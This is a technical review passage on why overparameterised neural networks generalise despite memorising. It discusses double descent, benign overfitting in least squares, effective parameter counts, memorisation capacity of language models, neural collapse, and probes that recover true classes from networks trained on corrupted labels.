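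Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) argued for this view in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They found that as a model grows, test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again, typically to below its earlier minimum. The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model can first fit the training set exactly. They called this pattern double descent. Textbooks had described only the first fall and the rise, a U-shaped curve that they said occurs because models that are too small miss real structure and models that are too large fit accidents of the sample.

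### Random features and small networks

Their cleanest experiments used random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training sets only the readout, using least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. With more features than samples, many readouts fit the training set exactly, and Belkin and colleagues took the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

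When models were trained on 10,000 MNIST images, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, test error fell sharply, dropping below that of the best small model. It was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Most of these experiments used wave-shaped features, but random ReLU neurons gave very similar curves.

The norm of the readout also peaked at the threshold and fell afterwards, and their explanation is based on this. At the threshold, essentially only one readout fits every sample, and its weights have to be as large as that fit requires. With more features, more readouts fit, so the smallest norm among them falls. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 random ReLU neurons and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 neurons looked much smoother.

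Belkin and colleagues then trained all the weights of small networks on 4,000 MNIST images. The threshold was about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden neurons), which is the number of samples times the number of classes. By the same rule, fitting ImageNet should take around a billion parameters, but Inception V3 fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer. The rule applies to matching every output to a target value, while correct classification only requires the right output to be the largest.

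The evidence from these small networks is weaker than the evidence from random features because of how Belkin and colleagues trained them. Each network below the threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while those above it started from fresh random weights. In *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on 4,200 MNIST images. When they moved the point at which the starting weights changed, the drop in test error moved with it. When they reused weights throughout, test error kept rising past the threshold. They attribute the drop to the freshly started networks having had much less training in total.

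Belkin and colleagues had also run a version with random starting weights at every size. The results were noisier but still showed double descent. So the criticism applies to the shape of the main curve, and doesn't show that small networks have no second descent.

For random features, Sa-Couto and colleagues accept the explanation based on small norms. They tested it with random ReLU neurons on 3,000 MNIST images, pulling the readout towards a random point instead of towards zero. The large models still fitted the training set, but the further the point was from zero, the worse they did on test images, until the second descent disappeared. Extra size therefore helped only when combined with a preference for small weights.

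### Deep networks and training time

Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) extended double descent to modern deep networks by replacing the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of samples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out their hypothesis that raising this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may lower or raise test error when the two are about equal.

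The hypothesis is informal, since it doesn't specify how far "well below" is, but it covers training time as well as network size. Longer training lets a network fit more samples, so Nakkiran and colleagues expected effective complexity to grow with training time. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) describes this idea as uniting double descent over size with double descent over time.

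*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) gives an example of the second kind. The study trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, for up to 4,000 epochs. Test error fell, rose and fell again during training in networks wide enough to fit every training sample, but it never fell a second time in narrower networks. So in a large enough network, the decline in held-out accuracy that Arpit and colleagues observed can be temporary.

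### The mechanism in least squares

Linear regression shows the same peak, and there we can calculate it. Suppose each of n samples has p independent random features with equal variance. The target is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ². We write r² for the sum of the squared true weights and γ for p/n, the number of parameters per sample. We use the smallest-norm solution, which gradient descent also reaches if the weights start at zero.

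Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess risk, which is the average squared error on new inputs beyond the noise in the new answers themselves. For large n and p it approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the two parts separately. For γ > 1, the first part is the signal that the model misses. With more features than samples, the n training inputs span only n of the p directions in feature space, and the smallest-norm solution puts no weight on the rest. A random n-dimensional subspace contains on average n/p = 1/γ of the squared length of the true weight vector, so the model misses the remaining 1 − 1/γ.

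The other part is noise that the model has fitted. Its size is (σ²/n) Σ 1/λᵢ, where the λᵢ measure how much the training inputs vary in each direction they span. When p is close to n, the inputs barely vary in some of these directions. To fit the noise there, the model needs very large weights, which cause large errors on new inputs. With many more features than samples, the smallest λᵢ move away from zero, so the fitted noise adds less error.

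With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give these values:

| Parameters per sample, γ | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk | Squared norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The models at γ = 0.9 and 1.1 do worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has an excess risk of 1. Past the threshold, the risk falls to a minimum of 0.75 at γ = 2, then rises back towards 1. This second descent doesn't reach the risk of the best small model. The model at γ = 0.5 has a third of the risk at γ = 2, and smaller models have even less.

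The last column also shows a limit of the norm-based explanation. Between γ = 2 and γ = 10, the norm keeps shrinking while the risk rises, because the model is losing signal along with noise. A small norm helps only if the true function also has a small norm relative to the available features.

This example favours small models, because even the smallest has every feature that matters. Hastie and colleagues also study cases where extra features bring new information. In one, small models lack some of the relevant features, and the lowest risk can lie above the threshold. In another, each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables. The risk can then keep falling as features are added past the threshold, so that the largest model is best, as Belkin and colleagues found on MNIST.

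Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. In the basic example, it beats the interpolating solution at every γ when the penalty is chosen optimally. With hidden variables and very many features, the best penalty shrinks to zero, so interpolating does as well as the best ridge regression.

In the basic example, the peak comes entirely from noisy labels, since setting σ² to zero removes it. But Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found that in random-feature models the error can grow without limit at the threshold even when every label is correct, and that wrong labels make it worse. They trace the peak to the interaction between two sources of randomness, the choice of training samples and the random first-layer weights. Combining many models to average over either source removes the peak.

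### What benign overfitting requires

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as it could have without fitting the noise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an informal recipe for it: a flexible model, a loss that requires fitting the data, and a preference for simpler solutions among those that fit.

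For linear regression, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) worked out more precise conditions, which depend on how the variation in the features is distributed. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose k strong directions carry the signal, and the inputs also vary slightly in m weak directions, where m is much larger than n. The smallest-norm solution fits the signal mainly with the strong directions and uses the weak ones to absorb the noise. By a rough calculation, the fitted noise then adds about

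σ²(k/n + n/m)

to the error on new inputs. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k weights from n samples, and the second is the cost of hiding n noise values in m directions. With 1,000 samples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the total is 0.02σ². With only 10,000 weak directions it is 0.11σ².

So the signal must lie in few directions compared with the number of samples, and there must be far more weak directions than samples. The weak directions must also be weak enough in total, or the solution will use them to fit the signal as well. The earlier example fails this last condition because all its directions are equally strong. As a result, at γ = 10 the noise does little harm but 90% of the signal is lost.

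Image classifiers do not fully meet such conditions, since test error in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. Fitting every sample is closer to harmless when most labels are right.

The 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng) reports that the peak in test error follows rigorously from the statistics of the data for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but that a full account for deep nonlinear networks "remains elusive". Recent proofs suggest that whether overfitting is harmful depends mainly on the sample size and the signal-to-noise ratio. Zhao warns against treating the least-squares formula as a law about neural networks, because deep networks also learn their features.

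### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent is partly a result of what is plotted on the horizontal axis. They re-examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues that did not use neural networks, starting with decision trees.

A decision tree sorts inputs into leaves and predicts the average training label in each. To add parameters, Belkin and colleagues first grew more leaves on a single tree and then, once it could grow no further, averaged over more and more full-grown trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, neither produced a double descent. Test error followed an ordinary U-shape or fell steadily as they added leaves, and it only fell as they added trees. The peak appeared at the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove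 it by switching earlier.

A similar switch occurs in linear regression. Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm solution with p > n features is the same as compressing the p features to n combinations, without using the labels, and then fitting n weights to those combinations. Past the threshold, the number of fitted weights stays at n, and extra features only improve the combinations. By alternating between adding fitted weights and adding extra features, they produced curves with several peaks, some of them far from the threshold.

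They also propose a better measure of complexity. Each method they study predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels. If s(x) is the list of weights used for input x, the effective number of parameters on a set of inputs is

n × (the average of ‖s(x)‖² over those inputs).

For k-NN, which averages the labels of k neighbours, the effective number of parameters is n/k, so with 10,000 samples, 1-NN has 10,000 effective parameters and 10-NN has 1,000. In the least-squares example with n = 1,000, the effective number of parameters on new inputs is about 10,000 at γ = 1.1, 1,000 at γ = 2 and 111 at γ = 10. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this measure, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

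By this measure, an interpolating linear model does an exact lookup on a training input, as a hash table would, because it gives that input's own label a weight of 1 and every other label a weight of 0. On a new input, it spreads the weight over many labels, which is closer to k-NN with a large k. One set of model parameters can therefore produce both kinds of behaviour.

Curth and colleagues did not study neural networks, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) later extended the measure to them and found the same result on CIFAR-10, where larger networks did not necessarily learn more complex functions for test images. This agrees with Belkin and colleagues that larger models can end up simpler. The disagreement is about whether that overturns the classical curve or only shows that parameter count was a poor measure of complexity.

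### Is any of this new?

Wilson argues that none of these effects is mysterious or special to neural networks. Physicists had described double descent by 1989. A polynomial of degree 150 shows benign overfitting if training penalises its higher-order terms more heavily than its lower-order ones. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but can still fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process (a kernel method with a probabilistic interpretation) reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with partly wrong labels.

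Wilson also points to an older kind of theory that these effects don't defeat. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a model for everything it could fit. A countable-hypothesis bound instead depends on the particular function h that training picked. Before seeing the data, we give every possible function a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

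true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

If simpler functions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store h in compressed form. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, if we ignore the small δ term, a network compressed to 1,443 bits would have a true error at most 10 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised random labels needs at least about 166,000 bits to store them, which puts the bound on its error above 100% and makes it uninformative. This kind of bound therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, which is the test Zhang and colleagues set. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

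This answers the claim that no existing theory could describe what happens, but it leaves open why training finds compressible functions. Wilson suggests that as a network grows, the solutions that generalise fill far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found some with low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If that holds for large networks, the selection Belkin and colleagues describe comes more from the architecture than from gradient descent. But Wilson calls the reason for the preference an open question.

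Wilson attributes the second descent to a fall in effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. Curth and colleagues object that a measure of this kind doesn't fall past the threshold in linear regression, so it can't explain the second descent in that case.

### How much language models can store

The experiments so far held the dataset fixed and made the model larger. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead held the model fixed and enlarged the dataset. To measure how much a model can store, they first trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, so each sequence contained 704 bits, and there was nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. The amount a model stored is the total number of bits in the sequences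 minus the number still needed to encode them using the model.

As the dataset grew, the amount the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These are lower bounds, since better-trained models might store more.

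They then trained models on real text. The loss on new text rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the information exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store samples individually has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

This is double descent in the opposite direction. In the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, the second descent happens when models can more than fit every sample, while here it happens when there are too many samples to fit. The least-squares formula covers both cases. With 1,000 parameters, increasing the number of samples from 500 to 909 raises the excess risk from 0.75 to 2.59, and increasing it to 2,000 lowers the risk to 0.25. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect and reports that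 Nakkiran and colleagues had also seen it in deep networks.

The results of Morris and colleagues are poor evidence that interpolation is harmless. They fit better with Chatterjee's tables, which generalised when they were too small to keep images apart. Exceeding a model's capacity helps it generalise only if the samples have something in common, and the randomly labelled points of Qi and colleagues did not.

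### Double descent and activation patterns

None of these experiments counted occupied patterns, and double descent doesn't directly imply anything about their number. Random ReLU features show that pattern counts and double descent are only loosely connected. Their first layer never changes, so an image's activation pattern doesn't depend on the labels or the readout. As the width grows, the redundancy ratio can only fall or stay the same, because extra neurons never merge patterns, while test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. No threshold on the ratio could therefore separate the models with low test error from those with high test error.

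Sa-Couto and colleagues showed the same thing at a single width by pulling the readout away from zero. The random neurons are the same, so the codes are identical for both readouts. Both readouts fit the training images, but only the one with small weights does well on new digits.

When training changes the first layer, the codes could in principle reflect the interpolation threshold. He and colleagues varied the width of trained networks and reported a gradual passage from the under-expressive to the sufficiently-expressive regime, with no peak. But their networks were too small to be likely to show one. By the rule of samples times classes, the threshold for 60,000 MNIST images is 600,000 parameters, or about 755 neurons in one hidden layer, and their widest network had 100. Their CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers had at most about 350,000 parameters, against a threshold of 500,000.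 Their critically-expressive regime is therefore probably not the interpolation threshold.

The other reason is that they mostly measured how well simple methods could classify the codes. In random-feature models, the peak comes from very large weights in the readout. k-NN on the codes ignores the readout, so its accuracy could improve smoothly while the network's own test error rose sharply.

One experiment could plot both against network width. With 4,000 MNIST training images, the threshold falls near 50 neurons, so networks with one hidden layer could be trained at widths from about 5 to 5,000, closely spaced around 50. Every network would start from fresh random weights, with several runs at each width and no early stopping or weight decay, since both can hide the peak. The measurements for each network would be the test error, the norm of the readout, the redundancy ratio on training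 and held-out images, and the accuracy of k-NN on the codes. Everything would then be repeated with 20% wrong labels, with fully shuffled labels, and with the first layer frozen.

If the ratio reaches zero well before 50 neurons and stays there through the peak, the regimes of He and colleagues reflect the length of the code and are unrelated to interpolation. If the ratio changes near the peak in the trained networks but not in the frozen ones, training is rearranging the codes where fitting is hardest. The run with shuffled labels would then show whether that rearrangement depends on having a rule to learn.

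## The representation-learning view: how the codes are arranged

On the representation-learning view, a network generalises when its layers bring inputs of one class close together and keep different classes apart. A simple rule applied to the representation, such as a weighted sum or a vote among neighbours, then works for new inputs as well as for the training samples. Whether this happens depends on which codes are close together, and that can change while the number of codes stays the same.

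Suppose four training samples have the codes 1100, 1101, 0011 and 0010, and a new input has the code 1110. If the first two samples are plus and the other two are minus, the new input's nearest neighbour and a vote of its three nearest neighbours both give plus. If we swap the labels of 1101 and 0011, the nearest neighbour still gives plus, but the vote gives minus. Both cases have four occupied patterns and a redundancy ratio of 0, but nearby codes have the same label only in the first.

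### Do trained networks behave like k-NN?

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, trained a wide ResNet, a small convolutional network and an MLP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then classified images by k-NN, with k = 30, using the representation just before each network's last layer. k-NN was as accurate on test images as the network. By the end of training, k-NN and the deepest network also agreed on almost every test image. They conclude that a network learns a measure of distance suited to the data and then, in effect, classifies by looking up the nearest training samples.

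The network's agreement with k-NN supports the claim that training arranges images by class, but it doesn't show that the network does anything like a nearest-neighbour search. If a network and a k-NN classifier each classify 95% of the images correctly, they must agree on at least 90%, however they work. Logistic regression and a support vector machine (which fits the flat boundary with the widest margin) also agreed with the network very often, and neither uses neighbours. When classes form tight, well-separated groups, almost any reasonable rule gives the same answers.

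The comparison is more informative when the labels are random. Cohen and colleagues measured the difference between the class probabilities from k-NN and those from the network. With true labels, this difference changed in the same way on training and test images throughout training. With random labels, it did so only until the network had fitted every training label. After that, it fell towards zero on the training images, but rose and then levelled off on the test images. They saw a similar split between training and test images with true labels when they made the network overfit by training it on part of the data without augmentation or weight decay.

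So on its training images, a network that has memorised random labels looks like a perfect k-NN classifier, and only held-out images reveal the difference. With k = 30, an image's own label is only one vote in 30, so k-NN can match a network that gives the random label high probability only if nearly all the other neighbours have that label too. The network must therefore have grouped together images that have nothing in common except an arbitrary label, which an exact lookup table would not need to do.

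Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, argue that networks differ qualitatively from k-NN. A training set completely determines a k-NN classifier, so they asked whether it also determines what a network learns. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, two of them identical except for their starting weights, then trained all four again with random labels. To compare two networks, they used an image generator trained on the same photographs. For each class, they searched for the generated image that the first network assigned most strongly to that class, then ran it through the second network.

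Networks trained on true labels responded almost identically, even when their sizes and architectures differed, whereas those trained on random labels disagreed even when only their starting weights differed. Gu and Tresp sum this up as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". Weight decay and data augmentation did not change how similar the memorising networks were to one another.

This rules out k-NN that uses the same distance measure for every network, as does the disagreement among Attri and Guth's 20 networks. It doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues, whose k-NN uses distances in each network's own representation, and it fits their finding that k-NN stops matching a memorising network on new images.

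### Where memorisation happens

Cohen and colleagues also applied the three simple classifiers to every layer of the wide ResNet. With true labels, the classifiers' accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer, but with random labels they could reproduce the training labels only from the last few layers.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, randomised half of the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained several convolutional networks until the networks fitted nearly all the labels. They then grouped the mislabelled images in two ways, by the random labels used in training and by their true classes, and measured how easily each layer's representation separates the groups.

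Their measure, manifold capacity, is the largest number of classes per dimension that a flat boundary can usually divide into two arbitrary sets. A flat boundary in N dimensions can usually divide about 2N random points in an arbitrary way. They used 50 images per class, so 2N points make up N/25 classes, and images with no grouping have a capacity of 0.04. The capacity rises when the images of each class lie closer together or vary in fewer directions.

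At peak test accuracy, the capacity for the true classes rose with depth for both the test images and the mislabelled images, even though the network was being trained to assign the mislabelled images to other classes. When the mislabelled images were grouped by their random labels, the capacity stayed near 0.04 in every layer.

By the end of training, only the last few layers had come to group the mislabelled images by their random labels, and the true classes of these images had become harder to separate there. The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the images by true class. Earlier work had led Stephenson and colleagues to expect a gradual transition with depth, and they had no ready explanation for such an abrupt one.

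They then tried to undo the memorisation by resetting only one layer of a fully trained VGG-16 network to its weights from an earlier epoch. When they reset the last convolutional layer, test accuracy recovered to more than 90% of its best during training, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorisation takes place mostly in the encoder, and narrows the location to its later part.

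Another intervention is to penalise memorisation during training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* does this with its own measure, which is based on predicting random labels. When a network was trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, the penalty made it fit fewer of them, while its accuracy on the correctly labelled training images stayed high. The penalty strength that separated fitting the correct labels from fitting the wrong ones particularly well also gave the highest test accuracy.

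Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the true classes come first. Consider the weight from neuron β in the last hidden layer to the output for class α. The part of its update that depends on the labels is proportional to

⟨ P(α|x) · (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β) ⟩,

where the brackets mean an average over the training samples. P(α|x) is 1 if sample x has the label α and 0 otherwise, φ_β(x) is the neuron's output for x, and φ̄_β is its average output. If images labelled α tend to activate the neuron more than average, their contributions add up. If the labels are random, the contributions mostly cancel.

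For example, suppose a neuron's output is on average half a standard deviation higher for cats than for other images. For 500 correctly labelled cats, the differences from the average add up to about 250 standard deviations. For 500 random images labelled "cat", the total is typically about 22, and may be positive or negative. The correct labels therefore dominate early training. This argument holds only near the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues saw that networks fit entirely random labels slowly at first and then quickly, and Gu and Tresp use a similar argument to explain why. Fitting speeds up once the network has mapped different-looking images with the same label to similar representations.

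The arrangement of the representation also follows double descent, though the number of patterns need not. Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels. In the fully trained networks, the number of directions in which each class of test images varied fell, rose and fell again as width increased, but the size of each class's group showed no such peak.

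### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network has fitted all its labels, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets. They found four changes in the last layer, which together they call neural collapse:

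- The representations of all training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and as far apart as possible, when measured from the overall mean. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
- The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
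- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The last of these follows from the others. If h is an input's representation and μ_c is the mean of class c, both measured from the overall mean, then

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 μ_c · h + ‖μ_c‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last once the means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest μ_c · h. Once the readout's weights line up with the means, the readout computes this quantity up to a constant factor, so the network classifies like a similarity table with one entry per class.

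Neural collapse is the real-valued counterpart of having few occupied patterns. If all the images in a class had identical outputs in a ReLU layer, they would share one pattern. The 60,000 training images of MNIST would occupy at most ten patterns, and the redundancy ratio would be above 0.9998. But collapse is never complete in practice. A neuron counts as on whether its output is 0.001 or 10, so small differences within a class can still produce many patterns.

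The earlier layers collapse less. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained an MLP with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most completely, and the first layer collapsed least. They present this as a preliminary result from one experiment, but it matches He and colleagues' finding that the number of occupied patterns falls from layer to layer.

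Papyan and colleagues say that collapse brings better generalisation. Test accuracy was higher in the last epoch than in the epoch when the network first fitted its training set for 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points. However, they chose each network's learning rate by its test error in the last epoch, which favours the later measurement. On ImageNet, two of the three networks got worse, and DenseNet fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. Even if the small average gain is real, other effects of the extra training could have caused it.

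### Does collapse depend on true labels, and does it reach test data?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect collapse with random labels. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, derived collapse in a model with no real encoder. Training can move each training sample's representation freely, and no other input has a representation. They note that such a model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set", but its representations still collapse. The model does not use the content of the images, so shuffling the labels would not affect the collapse.

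Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, tested a similar model on real networks by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Networks large enough to fit these labels collapsed too. Using less direct measurements, Cohen and colleagues and Stephenson and colleagues also found that late layers group training images by their random labels.

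Hui and colleagues distinguish two ways that collapse could extend to test data. In strong test collapse, every new input lands on the mean of its correct class. They argue that this can't happen in practice, because their definition requires it for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to classify as well as possible. In weak test collapse, every new input lands on one of the class points, possibly the wrong one. This is possible, but it doesn't imply good predictions, since a network could send new inputs to the points at random.

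They measured the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means, in several architectures and on five image datasets. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio fell towards zero on the training images but levelled off well above zero on the test images. Test collapse did not occur in any of their settings, and in some, even the training images did not collapse fully.

When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test images became more tightly grouped and the training images became less so. Training time may explain part of this, because they expect the training images to collapse completely at every training-set size if training lasts long enough. Still, at any realistic stopping point, the network with the most collapsed training set could generalise worst.

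Collapse can also remove information that a different task needs. Suppose a network learns to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10 and collapses so completely that every image maps to one of two points. A readout could then identify at most two of the ten original classes, which limits its accuracy to 20%. Hui and colleagues tested a milder case. They trained networks to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, saved them at different stages, and retrained each one to distinguish all eight classes. The more a network had collapsed before retraining, the lower its final accuracy. The same happened on MNIST when they first trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones.

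So on the representation-learning view, tight grouping of the training samples isn't enough for generalisation. The same layers must also place new samples of a class near its training samples, and we can't tell whether they do from the training representations or their codes.

### Recovering the true classes after memorisation

If the early layers of a network that has memorised wrong labels still group images by true class, their outputs should be enough to classify new images correctly. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, test this with a probe based on angles. For each class, they collect a layer's outputs for all the training images with that label, using the same corrupted labels the network was trained on. They then find the flat subspace through the origin that captures 99% of the variation in these outputs. The probe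 assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the layer's output for that image.

The table gives test accuracies, measured against true labels, for networks trained with 80% label corruption. The probe results are for the best layer. In the last column, the probe is built on the same network but from the true training labels.

| Network and data | Network trained on true labels | Network trained on corrupted labels | Probe built from corrupted labels | Probe built from true labels |
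|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 97.9% | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7% | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 18.3% | 29.3% | 43.7% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The angles aren't essential to the result, since k-NN, logistic regression and three other standard probes did about as well overall.

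The labels still carry a lot of information after 80% corruption, which helps explain the recovery. The corrupted labels are drawn at random from all ten classes, so some are correct by chance and only 72% of all labels are wrong. Among the MNIST images labelled 7, about 28% are sevens, and each other digit makes up about 8%. A method that summarises the whole group will therefore mostly pick up the sevens, whereas the network did badly because it fitted every label individually.

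One objection is that the generalisation may come from the probe rather than the codes. A probe is a classifier fitted to tens of thousands of samples, and it could do well on any representation that keeps similar images fairly close together, as even a layer of random weights does.

As a control, Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the same probe to untrained networks. At corruption levels above 20%, the probe on an untrained network was also more accurate than the trained network's own output. For the MLP on MNIST with 80% corruption, the probe did no better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The most impressive result in the table, the rise from 32% to 83%, is therefore not evidence that training on corrupted labels taught the network anything general. In most of the other cases, the probe was more accurate on at least one layer of the trained network than on the untrained network,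 and only that margin can count as learned.

Their reverse experiment strengthens the objection. They trained networks on true labels and built the probe from corrupted ones. On AlexNet with CIFAR-100 and 80% corruption, the probe reproduced nearly all of the corrupted training labels. The network was not trained on those labels, so the probe must have memorised them, which it can do because each training image helps define the subspace for its assigned label. If a probe can add memorisation that was not in the network, it can also add generalisation.

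A probe built from true labels is an even less direct measure of what the network learned, because it receives the correct answer for every training image. It can only show whether the classes are still separable, and they often are. For an MLP trained on completely random MNIST labels, this probe reached 95% accuracy on test images. For every trained network, it did better on at least one layer than on the untrained version, so training on wrong labels had not made the representation worse than a random one.

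The experiment in which Stephenson and colleagues restored one layer's weights is stronger evidence, because the recovered accuracy came from the network's own output rather than from a newly fitted probe. The restored weights came from an earlier point in training, so the result shows that the early layers had kept what the network learned before it memorised, but not that the memorising network could still use it without the restored weights.

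### Changing only the encoding

In a trained network, the encoder and the stored labels develop together, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an associative memory with a fixed encoder. The memory stores pairs of binary codes and is meant to recall the second code of a pair when given the first.

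One experiment paired each short user request with one of 150 purposes, such as asking about a credit score. The encoder represented each request by its words and groups of letters, giving more weight to rare ones. It then converted this representation into 128 bits by locality-sensitive hashing with random directions. The memory recalled the right purpose for 71.7% of the stored requests and 58.4% of new ones, compared with 0.7% for guessing.

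They then replaced the description with a text-blind one, which assigned each request a fixed random vector regardless of its wording, and kept everything else the same. Recall of stored requests fell to 0.349, still about 50 times chance, but accuracy on new requests fell to 0.008, no better than guessing.

The text-blind code is an ordinary hash, and the original code is a similarity hash. With 128 random bits, two requests almost never share a code, and most requests probably had their own code with the original encoder too. So of two encodings with about the same number of occupied patterns, one can generalise well and the other not at all, depending on how they arrange the codes.

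Agliari and colleagues conclude that the encoder determines generalisation and the storage rule contributes only the memory. The claim about generalisation is well supported, but the claim about memory is too simple, because changing the encoder also halved the recall of stored requests. Similar codes evidently help with recall too, presumably because stored requests with the same purpose reinforce one another.

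A similarity-preserving encoder still has to preserve the kind of similarity that matters for the task. In another experiment, the memory stored which immune receptors recognise which fragments of viruses and other targets. It recalled 0.997 of the stored pairs but was right about only 0.11 to 0.14 of new receptors. Receptors for the same target often have different sequences, so the encoder gave them distant codes. Unlike a trained network, this memory can't adjust its encoder to the labels, so the experiment shows why the arrangement of codes matters but not how training produces a good one.

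Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, followed such an arrangement as it formed and broke down in small language models. They trained the models on an artificial language in which any of 50 "M" words could come before any of 50 "N" words, and any of 50 "P" words before any of 50 "Q" words. They then created artificial words from points on the line between the average M and average P representations, and checked which kind of word the model predicted next.

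In the largest model, the predictions changed smoothly from N to Q along this line after only 300 training steps. The model had organised the space between the words it had seen, as a similarity code does. After 76,000 steps this structure had weakened, and it later disappeared. The model then gave N words a very low probability even at the centre of the M words, although it usually still predicted N after real M words. By that point the representation worked more like a set of exact keys. The smallest model didn't show this breakdown, but its training was also much shorter.

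They used a second artificial language to measure the memorisation. Encoding a six-word sentence takes 35.44 bits with uniform guessing and 20.93 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar. A model can encode training sentences in fewer than 20.93 bits only by memorising them. At first, the number of bits needed for training and held-out sentences fell together towards 20.93. In the larger models, the number later fell below 20.93 for training sentences but rose for held-out sentences.

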